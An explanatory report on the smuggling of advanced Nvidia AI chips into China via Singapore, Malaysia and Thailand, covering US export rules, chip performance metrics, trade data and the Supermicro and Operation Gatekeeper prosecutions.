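# The smuggling of high-end AI chips into China through third countries

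## What are the restricted chips, and when is sending them to China illegal?

Smuggling AI chips into China means shipping advanced American-designed processors to Chinese users without the export licence that US law requires. These chips train and run AI models. The US government began restricting their sale to China in August 2022 and has tightened and loosened the restrictions several times since. Large numbers have reached China anyway, mostly through companies in third countries that bought them as if for their own use. *Diversion and resale* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, puts the total through 2025 at hundreds of thousands of chips. Prosecutors have brought charges in several large cases, but courts have yet to test most of the allegations.

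Whether a shipment counts as smuggling depends on how powerful the chip is, who will operate it, and what its sellers knew.

### Accelerators, servers and racks

An AI accelerator is a chip that does thousands of small multiplications and additions at once, while an ordinary processor works quickly through a few long chains of instructions. Accelerators suit neural networks, which mostly involve multiplying large tables of numbers. They are often called GPUs (graphics processing units) because they originated in video games. Nvidia, the American company that leads the market, has sold successive models called the A100, H100, H200, B200 and B300. Its American rival AMD sells the MI250 and MI325X.

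A single chip is far too slow to train a large model. An H100 can do about 990 trillion operations per second on the 16-bit numbers common in training, and in practice perhaps 40% of that. At that rate, one H100 would need roughly 800 years for a training run of 10^25 operations, a scale that leading models had reached by 2023. Ten thousand of them would need about a month if they could share the work without loss. Each chip handles a slice of the data or the model, and the chips must exchange their results after every step, so slow links between them leave expensive hardware idle. A company trying to train a frontier model therefore wants thousands of matching chips in one place. Smaller lots are still useful for running finished models or for university research.

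Most buyers get accelerators on cards that plug into a server, in servers that hold eight of them, or in racks that hold 72. Server makers such as Supermicro, Dell and Asus build machines around Nvidia's parts and sell them to data centres, directly or through distributors. Nvidia may therefore be two or three sales away from the end user, the party that will operate the chips, which may not be the buyer on the invoice. The US controls cover the servers as well as the chips inside them. Epoch AI's case figures imply a manufacturer's price of about $25,000 for an H100, and resale prices could be one and a half to two times as high.

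### Measuring a chip

US rules sort chips by total processing performance (TPP). The Bureau of Industry and Security (2023), the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls and goes by the initials BIS, defines it as

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation,

where MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate computations (D = A × B + C) that the chip can do per second, in trillions. The factor of 2 is there because the industry counts each such computation as two operations, one multiplication and one addition. Manufacturers' data sheets already count that way, so in practice TPP is the advertised speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length. A chip that does 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits has a TPP of 4,800, and so does a chip that does 300 trillion at 16 bits. Where a chip scores differently at different bit lengths, the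 highest score counts.

For the H100, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion 8-bit operations per second. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its tables, and BIS accepts only the speed without it (the "dense" speed), which is half as high:

1,979 × 8 = 15,832.

The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026), a lawyers' guide to the latest rules, gives the same number. That number is more than three times the 4,800 at which the strictest controls begin.

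Smugglers deal in several generations of chip, so a count of units can mislead. Researchers convert the units into H100-equivalents (H100e), the number of H100s that would supply the same computing capacity. Epoch AI bases this conversion on dense 8-bit speed. A B200 has a TPP of 36,000, which means 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits. An H100 performs 1,979 trillion, so one B200 is worth about 2.3 H100e. Epoch AI converts a batch of 400 A100s into 126 H100e, or about 0.32 for each A100.

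| Unit | TPP | H100e |
|---|---|---|
| H20 (Nvidia's reduced model for China) | 2,368 | 0.15 |
| A100 | about 4,990 | 0.32 |
| H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 1 |
| B200 | 36,000 | 2.3 |
| B300 | 54,000 | about 2.3 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,656 | 8 |
| Server with eight B200s | 288,000 | 18 |
| Rack with 72 B200s | 2,592,000 | 164 |

The B300 line is correct, although it looks like a mistake. The chip's TPP is based on 4-bit arithmetic, at which it is much faster than the B200, while at 8 bits the two chips are about equal. H100e also doesn't account for memory, so the H200 counts as one H100e even though it has more and faster memory than the H100 and is better for many jobs.

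### The controls from August 2022 to January 2026

The restrictions began with letters that bound only the companies that received them. On 26 August 2022 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence, with immediate effect, to export the A100 and H100 to China or Russia. AMD received new restrictions on its MI250. Officials cited the risk that a military user in China might obtain the products, directly or by diversion, according to Mondaq, which publishes law firms' briefings.

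A general rule issued on 7 October 2022 then required any exporter to get a licence before sending advanced chips, or computers containing them, to China or Macau. BIS argued that AI models trained on such chips could help to design weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons and surveillance systems. But the rule covered a chip only if it combined high processing speed with very fast links to other chips, so Nvidia soon offered Chinese customers the A800 and H800, which had slower links but otherwise much the same power.

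BIS closed that gap with its rule of October 2023, which took effect on 17 November and dropped the test of link speed. A data-centre chip fell under the strictest controls if its TPP reached 4,800, or if its TPP reached 1,600 and it had a high enough TPP per square millimetre of silicon. The density test made it harder to get round the limit by using many small chips instead of one large one. A lower tier of controls, starting in most cases at a TPP of 2,400, covered weaker data-centre chips.

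The same rule also required licences for exports to several dozen more countries, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia, because BIS feared that chips would pass through them to China. BIS would presume approval for those countries, but denial for China and the other countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5 in the regulations). It would also presume denial for any company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in an embargoed country, wherever the company wanted the chips sent.

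Nvidia then designed the H20 for the Chinese market, with a TPP of 2,368, just below the 2,400 threshold. In April 2025 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on the H20. It lifted the restriction in July, but China then restricted imports of the chip, as Epoch AI notes, so ordinary trade did not resume.

The largest loosening came on 15 January 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second from presumed denial to case-by-case review. This covers the H200 and AMD's MI325X but not the B200 or B300. To qualify, the exporter must certify that sales to China will not delay orders from American customers, and that shipments to China and Macau will not exceed half the volume shipped to customers in the United States.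 An independent American laboratory must also test samples before export, and the Chinese recipient must screen its own customers.

The January rule allows case-by-case review only for exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. BIS still presumes that it will refuse a licence if a company in Singapore wants to send H200s it already owns to Shanghai, or if a Chinese company wants H200s for a data centre in Malaysia. So whether an H200 in China was smuggled can depend on the route it took.

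### Why a sale to Malaysia or Singapore usually needed no licence

Neither country belonged to the groups for which the 2023 rule required a licence. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which would have required licences almost worldwide. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) recounts that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and it never did. In practice, a Malaysian-owned company could buy a thousand servers without a US licence until 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) extended the 2023 requirement to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American-owned buyers.

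Such a sale became unlawful in three main ways.

A sale to a buyer in Malaysia needed a licence if the seller knew that the chips were for a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, even if the machines were never to leave Malaysia. A seller who knows that the buyer will ship the servers on to China is also taking part in an unlicensed export to China. "Knowledge" in these regulations includes awareness of a high probability, so a seller cannot protect itself by choosing not to investigate. If there is a red flag, meaning a sign that something is wrong with the transaction, the seller must make inquiries before going ahead.

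The last way required no fault by the seller. A buyer that received the chips lawfully and then sent them to China without a licence committed an unlawful re-export, which is the shipment of a US-controlled item from one foreign country to another. The chips remain under US jurisdiction wherever they go. Nvidia's processors are mostly made in Taiwan, but BIS claims authority over foreign-made chips that derive from American technology, so a trader who has never been to the United States can break US export law. It has also become harder to claim ignorance since the 2023 rule, which made US exporters print these chips' control classification on the commercial invoice.

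Under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the regulations, only wilful violations are crimes. Evidence that servers ended up in China therefore does not by itself prove that a particular seller or broker committed a crime.

### Licensed sale, transshipment, diversion and remote access

Reports on the chip trade often run these four together, and a single server with eight H200s is enough to separate them.

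If an exporter in California obtains a licence under the January 2026 rule and ships a server to the Shanghai data centre named in the licence, that is a licensed sale and not smuggling.

Suppose instead that a factory in Taiwan sends the server through the port of Singapore to a data centre in Malaysia, whose Malaysian owner installs and runs it. This is transshipment, which means moving goods through a third country on the way to their destination. It is lawful in itself and very common, since Singapore is one of the world's major ports.

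If the Malaysian owner then sends the server to Shanghai without a licence, that is diversion, meaning the goods have gone to a user or country other than the one declared or permitted. Diversion can also happen without crossing a border. If the owner hands the server to the Malaysian subsidiary of a Chinese company, US rules treat this as a transfer within a foreign country, which needs a licence just as a shipment would. The legal distinction between transshipment and diversion therefore depends on whether the server reaches and stays with a permitted user, and has little to do with the route. Until the server leaves that user, the paperwork for an honest purchase and a dishonest one can look identical. Many of the alleged schemes rely on this by using a front company, a firm that poses as the end user while buying for someone else.

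Finally, suppose the server stays where it is, under its declared owner, and engineers in Shanghai log in over the internet to train a model on it. This is remote access, which WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) describes as using the computing power of chips in another company's data centre, typically for a fee, without receiving the hardware. Chinese companies did this in Southeast Asia, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026). As late as April 2026, Epoch AI described the practice as generally permitted, subject to limits on end use and checks against sanctions lists. BIS had advised that a company providing computing capacity falls outside the export regulations because it ships nothing to its customer.

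The November 2026 rule restricts large-scale remote access. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) also now maintains that its 2023 rule already covered data centres whose main user was a Chinese company, a claim that Morrison Foerster calls contestable. The 2023 text's stated purpose, to keep Chinese companies from training models on servers abroad, supports BIS's reading. But its example was a cloud provider headquartered in China that owns or operates chips overseas, not a Chinese company that rents computing time from a Malaysian data centre. Either way, rented computing is different from smuggled hardware, and Epoch AI leaves it out of its smuggling estimate.

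Selling export-controlled chips within China is not illegal under Chinese law, as Epoch AI points out. US rules forbid unlicensed transfers there, but American investigators have no power to conduct raids in China. Dealers can therefore offer restricted chips fairly openly, and reporters have interviewed them and seen their sales contracts.

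## Why do only a few countries buy these chips in large numbers?

A handful of companies own most of the world's accelerators, and most of the chips are in the United States. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that the United States has 72% of the AI computing power supplied since 2022 and China has about 10%, including the chips China makes itself. That leaves about 18% for all other countries. The October 2026 estimate is based on customs records, so it measures where chips ended up, not who paid for them.

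The American share has been growing. Banyan Hill's *Chart of the Week*, an investment newsletter that relays the same data, reports that the United States received 60 to 63% of each year's new computing power from 2022 to 2024, about 72% in 2025 and 78% in the first half of 2026. China received 18% of the chips, but they were weaker on average and supplied less than 10% of the computing power.

An older count, based on a list of individual installations, gives a similar result. In May 2025 the United States had about three-quarters of the total performance of the GPU clusters Epoch AI knew of, and China had 15%. The list covers only an estimated 10 to 20% of the world's cluster performance, according to the technology site Tech Jacks Solutions, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese entries as a lower bound because China publishes little about its machines.

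Ownership is also concentrated. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, the cloud and internet companies known as hyperscalers, held 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone has about a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, mostly in chips it designed itself, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The 71% is not directly comparable with the 72%, because it includes data centres that American companies own abroad. It may also be slightly too low, because the day after publishing it, Epoch AI corrected an error that had inflated the world total by around 5% (*Changelog*, 2026).

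In 2025 the Oxford researchers Vili Lehdonvirta, Zoe Jay Hawkins and Boxi Wu counted the places where cloud providers offer AI chips, rather than the chips themselves. They checked the customer websites of nine leading providers and found 225 cloud regions, or clusters of large, linked data centres. Only 132 of the regions, in 33 countries, had AI accelerators, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* (other press accounts say 32 countries). Nine of those countries had only chips suited to running finished models. Brazil was the only South American country on the list, and South Africa the only African one. American companies ran 87 of the 132 regions, Chinese companies 39 and European companies six, according to The Decoder.

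*Compute North vs. Compute South*, an earlier Oxford paper, called countries with no such region the "Compute Desert". The Oxford counts cover only the public cloud, where anyone can rent a machine, so they miss clusters that a company or government keeps for itself. They also count a small region the same as a huge one.

### What a large buyer needs

Price rules out many buyers. Accelerators cost tens of thousands of dollars each, according to Epoch AI's *Topic Overview* (2026), and training a large model takes far more than a few dozen. Epoch AI's *Methodology* reports that Google had ordered 400,000 of Nvidia's GB200s by August 2024 for about $15 billion, or $37,500 each. Epoch AI assumes that hyperscalers pay less than the average customer, so a newcomer should expect to pay more. The Oxford Internet Institute observes that governments have struggled to finance public alternatives to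 the big clouds. In Africa, a project led by the Zimbabwean billionaire Strive Masiyiwa has $500 million for five data centres, according to TechRepublic's *Global Divide*. Even if the project spent all of that on accelerators and none on buildings, it could buy only about 13,000 at Google's price.

The chips also need a great deal of electricity, nearly all of which they turn into heat. The accelerators that Epoch AI tracks already draw more than 10 gigawatts in total, not counting the servers and buildings around them, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* uses the rule of thumb that a whole site draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips. Cooling gets harder as manufacturers pack the chips closer together. A rack of 72 chips rated at 1,000 watts each gives off at least 72 kilowatts of heat, which an ordinary server room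 cannot remove. Even the hyperscalers cancelled or delayed some of their early orders for 72-chip racks because the racks overheated.

Small countries also can't easily pool their machines. Training needs fast links between the chips, and methods for spreading it across distant sites were still at an early stage when the Oxford Internet Institute described them. The network inside a large cluster requires specialised engineering, and the people with experience of running one mostly work for companies that already have one. Staff shortages have been measured less than price or power, so it's hard to say how much they hold buyers back. Installation is also slow. Epoch AI allows weeks or months between the delivery of the hardware and the day a cluster starts work.

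The owner also has to keep the chips busy. Epoch AI describes three main uses among the hyperscalers: renting chips to AI developers and other cloud customers, training and running their own models, and powering products such as advertising and search. Very few companies have enough of any of this work to keep ten thousand accelerators running around the clock. A bank or university in a mid-sized country has enough for only a few servers. OpenAI and Anthropic have enough for far more, but they rent nearly all their computing from American cloud companies instead of buying chips.

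A data centre in such a country therefore needs foreign tenants to grow large, and in Southeast Asia some of them are Chinese. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* describes Chinese AI companies using rented clusters there for their most advanced work. So a Malaysian company may have had a real use for far more chips than the Malaysian economy could use, without sending any to China.

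Supply is the remaining obstacle, because demand for accelerators has exceeded production for years and a few large customers take much of what is made. Nvidia's top four or five customers have provided about half of its data-centre revenue since 2024. The research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 chips, Meta 224,000, Amazon 196,000, Google 169,000 and Oracle 125,000. That totals 1.2 million, compared with the roughly 2.7 million chips of the H100's generation that Epoch AI estimates Nvidia sold that year. By January 2025, Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Meta had each ordered at least $10 billion of next-generation racks.

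These numbers show who got the chips, but they don't show that Nvidia turned smaller customers away. Nvidia has a reason to sell to them, because a company that depends on five buyers is in a weak position. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* argues that fear of this dependence pushed Nvidia towards smaller cloud companies in Asia. Customers other than the hyperscalers led the growth of its data-centre sales in the quarter to January 2026. So a smaller buyer with enough money can get chips, though it may have to wait.

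### What 10,000 accelerators cost and consume

A cluster of 10,000 B200s is large for most countries but modest for a hyperscaler. A rough estimate of its requirements takes the price per accelerator from Google's order, counting each GB200 as one. A standard server holds eight chips and a large rack holds 72, the same rack count that Air Street Press' *State of AI Report Compute Index 2026* (2026) uses. Nvidia rates a B200 at about 1,000 watts, and Epoch AI's rule of thumb doubles that to cover cooling and everything else on the site.

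| Item | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase price | 10,000 × $37,500 | $375 million |
| Machines | 10,000 ÷ 8, or 10,000 ÷ 72 | 1,250 servers, or 139 racks |
| Power for the chips | 10,000 × 1,000 W | 10 MW |
| Power for the whole site, with cooling | 10 MW × 2 | 20 MW |
| Electricity in a year | 20 MW × 8,760 hours | 175 GWh |
| Computing capacity | 10,000 × 2.3 | about 23,000 H100e |

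Data from an existing cluster support the power figure. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz et al., 2025) lists Colossus, the cluster Elon Musk's xAI built in Memphis, at 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 300 MW. That is 1.5 kW per chip, or 15 MW for 10,000 chips. The B200 draws more power than those older models, so 20 MW is about right.

The $375 million excludes the building and its electrical plant, and may exclude some of the network equipment. It is still large compared with the electricity bill, which would be about $14 million a year at an illustrative 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. If the chips last five years, they lose $75 million in value each year, or about $205,000 a day, whether or not anyone uses them. Cheap electricity therefore can't make up for leaving half the cluster idle.

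TRG Datacenters' *The World's Top AI Superpowers in 2025*, a ranking compiled that year from Epoch AI's cluster list, credits Finland, which has fewer than six million people, with five AI clusters. Together they have 110 MW of power and computing capacity of 72,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). The 10,000 B200s would equal 18% of that power and almost a third of that computing capacity. The ranking lists only 25 MW and 51,000 H100e for Germany, so the same chips would equal four-fifths of its listed power and nearly half of its listed computing capacity.

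The ranking is good only for orders of magnitude. It omits clusters that Epoch AI doesn't know about, and it must include planned ones, because it gives the United Arab Emirates 23.1 million H100e, while the whole world had 17.1 million, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026). Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* offers a more reliable comparison. It adds up all known European AI data centres of 10 MW or more and projects about 2 gigawatts by the end of 2026. One cluster of 10,000 B200s would use 20 MW, or about 1% of that. A trading company that orders that many chips must have the capacity ready somewhere, or have a customer who does.

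### The country billed, the country shipped to and the country of use

Nvidia's sales by country do not show where its chips go. In the quarter to October 2024, Nvidia attributed 22% of its revenue to Singapore, more than to any other country except the United States. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek attracted worldwide attention with a cheap and capable AI model, and American officials began to ask whether it had obtained restricted chips through Southeast Asia. Singapore's large share of Nvidia's revenue seemed to suggest that it might have.

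Singapore's second minister for trade and industry, Tan See Leng, told parliament on 18 February 2025 that Nvidia products physically delivered to Singapore in the quarter in question made up less than 1% of the company's revenue, Heijmans (2025) reported for Bloomberg. Singapore's Ministry of Trade and Industry said in its *Oral reply to PQs on Singapore’s approach to export controls* that these products went mainly to large enterprises and the Singapore government. The ministry understood that the rest of the revenue billed to Singapore involved no shipment into the country.

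Both percentages can be true because Nvidia reported sales by the address on the invoice. Its spokesperson said that the filings gave "bill to" and not "ship to" locations, and that many customers used business entities in Singapore to buy products for the US and the West, according to The Star's *Nvidia expected to abide by US export curbs, Singapore laws, says ministry* (2025). A later quarterly filing, quoted by Wccftech, again attributed 22% of revenue to Singapore and said the goods were "almost always shipped elsewhere". Over the financial year to January 2025, Singapore accounted for $23.7 billion of billings, or 18%, while shipments to the country came to less than 2%, according to Voronoi's *Nvidia Sales Revenue by Geographic Distribution (2010–2024)*.

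The same server can be counted under different countries in different records. For example, an American cloud company might buy a server through a subsidiary in Singapore, have it assembled in Mexico and sent to a data centre in Virginia, and rent it over the internet to a British company. This arrangement is legal and not unusual. Nvidia's accounts would show a sale to Singapore. American customs would record an import from Mexico, which supplies roughly a quarter of US imports of AI-related goods, according to Business Today's *AI boom widens US trade deficit by $200 billion*. The server would run in the United States, and its user would be in Britain.

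The Singapore percentages are shares of Nvidia's revenue, which includes sales of other products, such as graphics cards for games. Some news reports, including Head Topics' *US Tightens AI Chip Exports to Singapore and Malaysia*, treat the 1% as a share of chips. Singapore produces about half a percent of the world's economic output, so a 1% share makes it a large user of Nvidia products for its size, although a far smaller one than it appeared from the invoices.

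Nvidia has since changed its method. In the *Segment Information* note of its annual report for the year to January 2026, it sorts revenue by the location of the customer's headquarters and warns that the end customer and the shipping address may be elsewhere. An American company's purchase through Singapore now counts as American revenue, so a fall in Singapore's share after the change would not be evidence that trade through Singapore had declined.

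The gap between 22% and 1% neither shows that anyone smuggled chips nor rules it out. The ministry reported what entered Singapore, and Nvidia said that many customers there were buying for the West, but neither broke down the remaining goods by destination. A Singapore company could have paid for servers, had them delivered to Malaysia and sent them on to China without changing either percentage.

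Customs records track the physical movement of goods more closely, but the trade category that analysts often use for AI chips covers processors of every kind. Countries imported $304 billion worth of goods under it in 2023, according to OEC's *AI Infrastructure Trade Flows* (2026), more than twice Nvidia's entire revenue of $130 billion in the year to January 2025. Hong Kong ranked first among the importers and Singapore third, largely because both are trading ports that re-export much of what they receive. Even a perfect record of deliveries would show only where each machine is, not who uses it, because many of the largest clusters are open to remote customers, as Pilz and colleagues point out.

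### New buyers with ordinary reasons

Several countries that bought few accelerators before 2023 now buy them in large numbers or plan to, and most have reasons that don't involve China.

The Gulf states have the largest plans. TRG's ranking lists 6,400 MW of AI capacity for the United Arab Emirates and 2,400 MW for Saudi Arabia. Most of that capacity cannot have been built by the time the ranking appeared. Both governments have oil revenue to invest and plenty of energy. India, with 1,100 MW on the same list, subsidises AI infrastructure, and Brazil has pledged $4 billion for it, according to TechRepublic. Brazil is also an obvious place for machines serving the rest of South America, since no other country on the continent appeared in the Oxford count.

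Malaysia has become a regional hub for data centres of all kinds. It has attracted nearly $100 billion of investment in them since 2021 and has approved 117 projects, according to Head Topics. Projects on that scale would raise chip imports steeply even if no chips were re-exported.

Chris McGuire, who worked on technology policy at the National Security Council under President Biden, takes a less favourable view of the Southeast Asian figures. He told ChinaTalk that four countries in the region ranked among the world's top eight for AI chip imports relative to GDP: Singapore was third, Malaysia fourth, Thailand fifth and Indonesia eighth. He thought the demand that used to go to China had moved to these countries. But any small economy that hosts computers for its neighbours will rank high on this measure. Demand from China could also have moved there either through smuggling or through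 Chinese companies renting computers that stayed in place, and McGuire himself mentions data centres in Brazil for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok. Import totals don't separate chips for local customers from those for Chinese tenants or those that will soon leave the country again.

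## How do smuggled chips travel to China?

Smugglers take restricted chips to China because customers there pay far more than the legal market price. American prosecutors have given the most detailed accounts of how the chips get there.

### What the trade pays

Epoch AI's list of reported cases gives both a purchase price and a resale price for two deals. The dealer Leslie Zhou bought about $50 million worth of chips and resold them for $103 million, a mark-up of 106%. A dealer known only as Mike bought 4,800 chips for $180 million and resold them for $230 million, a mark-up of 28%. Both accounts come from journalists' investigations, not court records.

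Mike's customers paid about $48,000 per chip and Zhou's about $51,500. A third dealer, who calls himself William, sold 2,400 chips for $120 million, or $50,000 each. The price in China was therefore similar in all three deals, and the mark-up seems to have depended mostly on what the dealer had paid. These unit prices are rough, because Epoch AI may have derived some of the chip counts, including Zhou's, from an assumed purchase price.

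Margins this large let a smuggler lose some of the goods and still break even. Leaving other costs aside, the share that a smuggler can afford to lose is

1 − (purchase price ÷ resale price),

which comes to 51% for Zhou's deal and 22% for Mike's. The true figures must be lower, because freight companies, brokers and the front company all need paying. The formula also ignores the risk of prison. But it does suggest that seizing an occasional shipment would not make the business unprofitable.

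Some participants may not receive any of the mark-up. An executive at a server maker benefits from a large order even at the normal price, and prosecutors in the largest case say the defendants acted to drive sales and generate revenue.

### From order to delivery

The chain begins with a customer in China who needs a buyer that a supplier will accept. A broker finds or sets up this buyer, which may be a working business, a shell company or just a borrowed company name. The buyer orders the machines and tells the supplier, in documents or messages, that it will use them itself.

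The supplier then delivers the servers to a country such as Thailand, Malaysia or Singapore, where until November 2026 most buyers needed no US licence. Someone there repacks them in plain boxes, or changes the labels or the description of the goods. This is the first physical step that an honest buyer would have no reason to take, since a company that planned to use the servers would unpack and install them. A freight company then carries the boxes to mainland China or Hong Kong, and exports to either require a US licence.

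Smuggled chips may have a customer before they leave the factory. Prosecutors in the Supermicro case say the defendants exchanged messages about how many servers to order and where in China to send them. Other chips go to dealers who look for customers themselves. One vendor told the New York Times in 2024 that companies ordered 200 or 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000, according to Epoch AI. A much larger dealer, Gate of the Era, sold almost $400 million worth in about three months in 2025, the Financial Times reported.

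### The Supermicro case

On 19 March 2026 federal prosecutors in New York unsealed an indictment against three people associated with Supermicro, the Californian server maker. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company in 1993 and was a senior vice president and board member. Ruei-Tsang "Steven" Chang was a manager in its Taiwan office. Ting-Wei "Willy" Sun was an outside contractor, whom prosecutors call a broker and "fixer". Sun has since pleaded guilty, Liaw has pleaded not guilty, and Chang has not appeared in court.

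The main official account is the U.S. Department of Justice's press release *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, which summarises the indictment. According to prosecutors, Liaw and Chang worked with brokers who had customers in China. They directed executives of a Southeast Asian company, called "Company-1" in the indictment, to order servers from Supermicro. Many of the machines were assembled in the United States. They went first to Supermicro's facilities in Taiwan and then to Company-1, which had a logistics company repack them in unmarked boxes and ship them to China. The servers contained H100s, H200s and B200s, and nobody involved had a licence to send them to China.

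Prosecutors allege that in this case people inside the selling company helped to arrange the orders and deceived its compliance staff, who check that exports are legal. In most accounts of smuggling, an outsider deceives the seller.

#### How much reached China

Company-1 bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025, a total that headlines often misreport as the amount smuggled. Prosecutors give a figure for the diverted goods only for a few weeks between late April and mid-May 2025, when at least $510 million worth, about a fifth of the total, allegedly went to China. In a passage of the indictment quoted by Epoch AI, they also allege that "most of the servers" went to China, which implies more than $1.25 billion worth.

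At the $37,500 per accelerator that Google paid for its GB200s, even the $510 million would buy 13,600 chips, more than enough for the 10,000-chip cluster costed earlier.

The timing may have been related to the AI Diffusion Rule, which was due to take effect in mid-May 2025. Buyers that expected to need a licence after that had good reason to order as much as possible first.

#### How the scheme allegedly survived its inspections

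Supermicro's compliance staff noticed Company-1 early. Company-1's orders brought in nearly $100 million in the quarter ending June 2024, and it was at one point Supermicro's eleventh most profitable customer. The table is based on the indictment, mainly as reported in Bloomberg's *US learnt to suspect Nvidia chips were smuggled to Alibaba via Thailand* (2026).

| Date | Check | Alleged response or result |
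|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Supermicro audits Company-1 and pauses shipments | The pause is temporary |
| April 2025 | Compliance staff pause shipments again | They soon lift the hold, and the $510 million of diversions begins late that month |
| August 2025 | Supermicro inspects Company-1's warehouses | Sun prepares by staging dummy servers |
| Several days later | BIS asks for a hold on all shipments to Company-1 | The hold is still in force in March 2026 |
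| December 2025 | A Commerce Department officer inspects the stored servers | Sun and a broker stage dummy servers again |

Prosecutors say Liaw and Chang worked to get the holds lifted. Company-1 needed to show that it had room for all the machines it was buying, so Chang allegedly helped produce false leases for data-centre space. He also arranged for a "friendly" auditor, according to *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026), a summary of the indictment. During the August inspection, Company-1 allegedly paid to entertain one of the auditors away from the site.

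The dummy servers were nonworking replicas, and prosecutors say there were thousands of them. Before the December inspection, Sun and a broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas and their boxes, then packed the replicas in Supermicro's boxes. Warehouse surveillance cameras recorded them at work, and the Justice Department has published stills from the footage.

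An inspector who only counted the boxes and read the serial numbers would have noticed nothing wrong. Switching on a machine would have exposed the deception at once, but a buyer can explain why servers in storage aren't running. A check that machines are installed is harder to cheat, though apparently not impossible. William's $120 million order for a Chinese maker of electrical appliances was large enough to require a visit by Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch AI still includes the order in its list of diversions, which leaves out those known to have failed.

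Supermicro had also looked into its exports in 2024, after its outside auditor resigned. A board member reviewed 11 export transactions and found no sign that anyone had evaded the controls or knew of any diversion. Gerut (2026), in *Supermicro investigation clears CEO in alleged $2.5 billion smuggling scheme*, notes that the alleged scheme was already running at the time.

#### Who Company-1 and its customers were

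The indictment does not name Company-1 or the Chinese customers. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that Company-1 is OBON Corp. of Bangkok, which announced in May 2024 that it would install Nvidia servers in a small data centre there. They said some of the servers went to the Chinese technology company Alibaba. Bloomberg could not reach OBON. Alibaba denies any business relationship with Supermicro or OBON and says it has never used banned Nvidia chips in its data centres. American authorities have not publicly accused OBON or Alibaba.

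Import records provide some independent support for the claim about OBON. Its imports under the trade code for AI servers fell steeply around the time of Supermicro's pause in October 2024. They recovered in 2025, rose sharply in April and May, and slowed again before the August inspection. This pattern closely matches the indictment's account of Company-1. The records don't confirm the claim about Alibaba, because they cover only imports into Thailand.

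#### Where the case stands

Sun pleaded guilty in Manhattan on 8 October 2026 under an agreement with prosecutors (Constantin, 2026, *Super Micro case ‘fixer’ pleads guilty to sending AI servers to China*). He admitted four counts: conspiring to violate export controls, to smuggle goods from the United States, to defraud the country and to obstruct justice (The Indian Express, *Super Micro contractor pleads guilty in scheme to divert AI servers*). The Justice Department's March announcement had listed only the first three. A judge will sentence him on 8 September 2027. The agreement's terms are not public, so it's unclear whether Sun will testify against the others (Tom's Hardware, *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China*).

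The plea makes it much harder to argue that no scheme existed. It does not prove what Liaw knew or did, and a conspiracy plea does not necessarily establish how many of the servers reached China.

Liaw pleaded not guilty on 1 April 2026 (Bloomberg, *Super Micro Co-Founder Pleads Not Guilty in China Smuggling Case*, 2026). His trial was due in November, but the court moved it to March 2027 after his lawyer disclosed that a grand jury had demanded documents from Supermicro. The lawyer argued that the documents could help the defence. Liaw faces up to 20 years in prison. Bloomberg reported in May that Chang had also pleaded not guilty, but this seems to conflict with the October reports that he had still not appeared in court and remained a fugitive.

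Supermicro itself is not a defendant. It said in *Super Micro Computer Issues Statement on Action by U.S. Attorney's Office* (2026) that the alleged conduct broke its policies and that it was cooperating with the government. In August 2026 it announced that an investigation led by independent directors had found no evidence that current senior managers knew of the scheme. It also said it had disciplined or dismissed employees in sales, technical support and business development. Gerut notes that the company gave few details of the findings, and that Taiwanese authorities had detained four of its employees for questioning in July.

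### Operation Gatekeeper

A smaller case in Houston is better established because the main defendant, Alan Hao Hsu, and his company, Hao Global, pleaded guilty to smuggling charges. Prosecutors unsealed some of the records on 8 December 2025 as part of an investigation they call Operation Gatekeeper. The local US attorney, Nicholas Ganjei, described the guilty pleas as the first conviction in an AI diversion case, according to KEDT's *Houston-area man pleads guilty to smuggling $160 million high-powered chips to China* (2025). Hsu's sentencing was set for February 2026.

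Hao Global was a front company that Hsu founded in 2014. It did no business until October 2024, when it began buying H100s and H200s from a supplier in North Carolina. It operated from a vacant office suite and gave a fake address, according to Covering Katy News' *Fort Bend man pleads guilty to smuggling military grade AI chips*. It had virtually no assets, but it received more than $50 million by wire transfer from companies and people with ties to China, including a logistics company in Hong Kong. A front company therefore doesn't need its own capital if its customers pay in advance.

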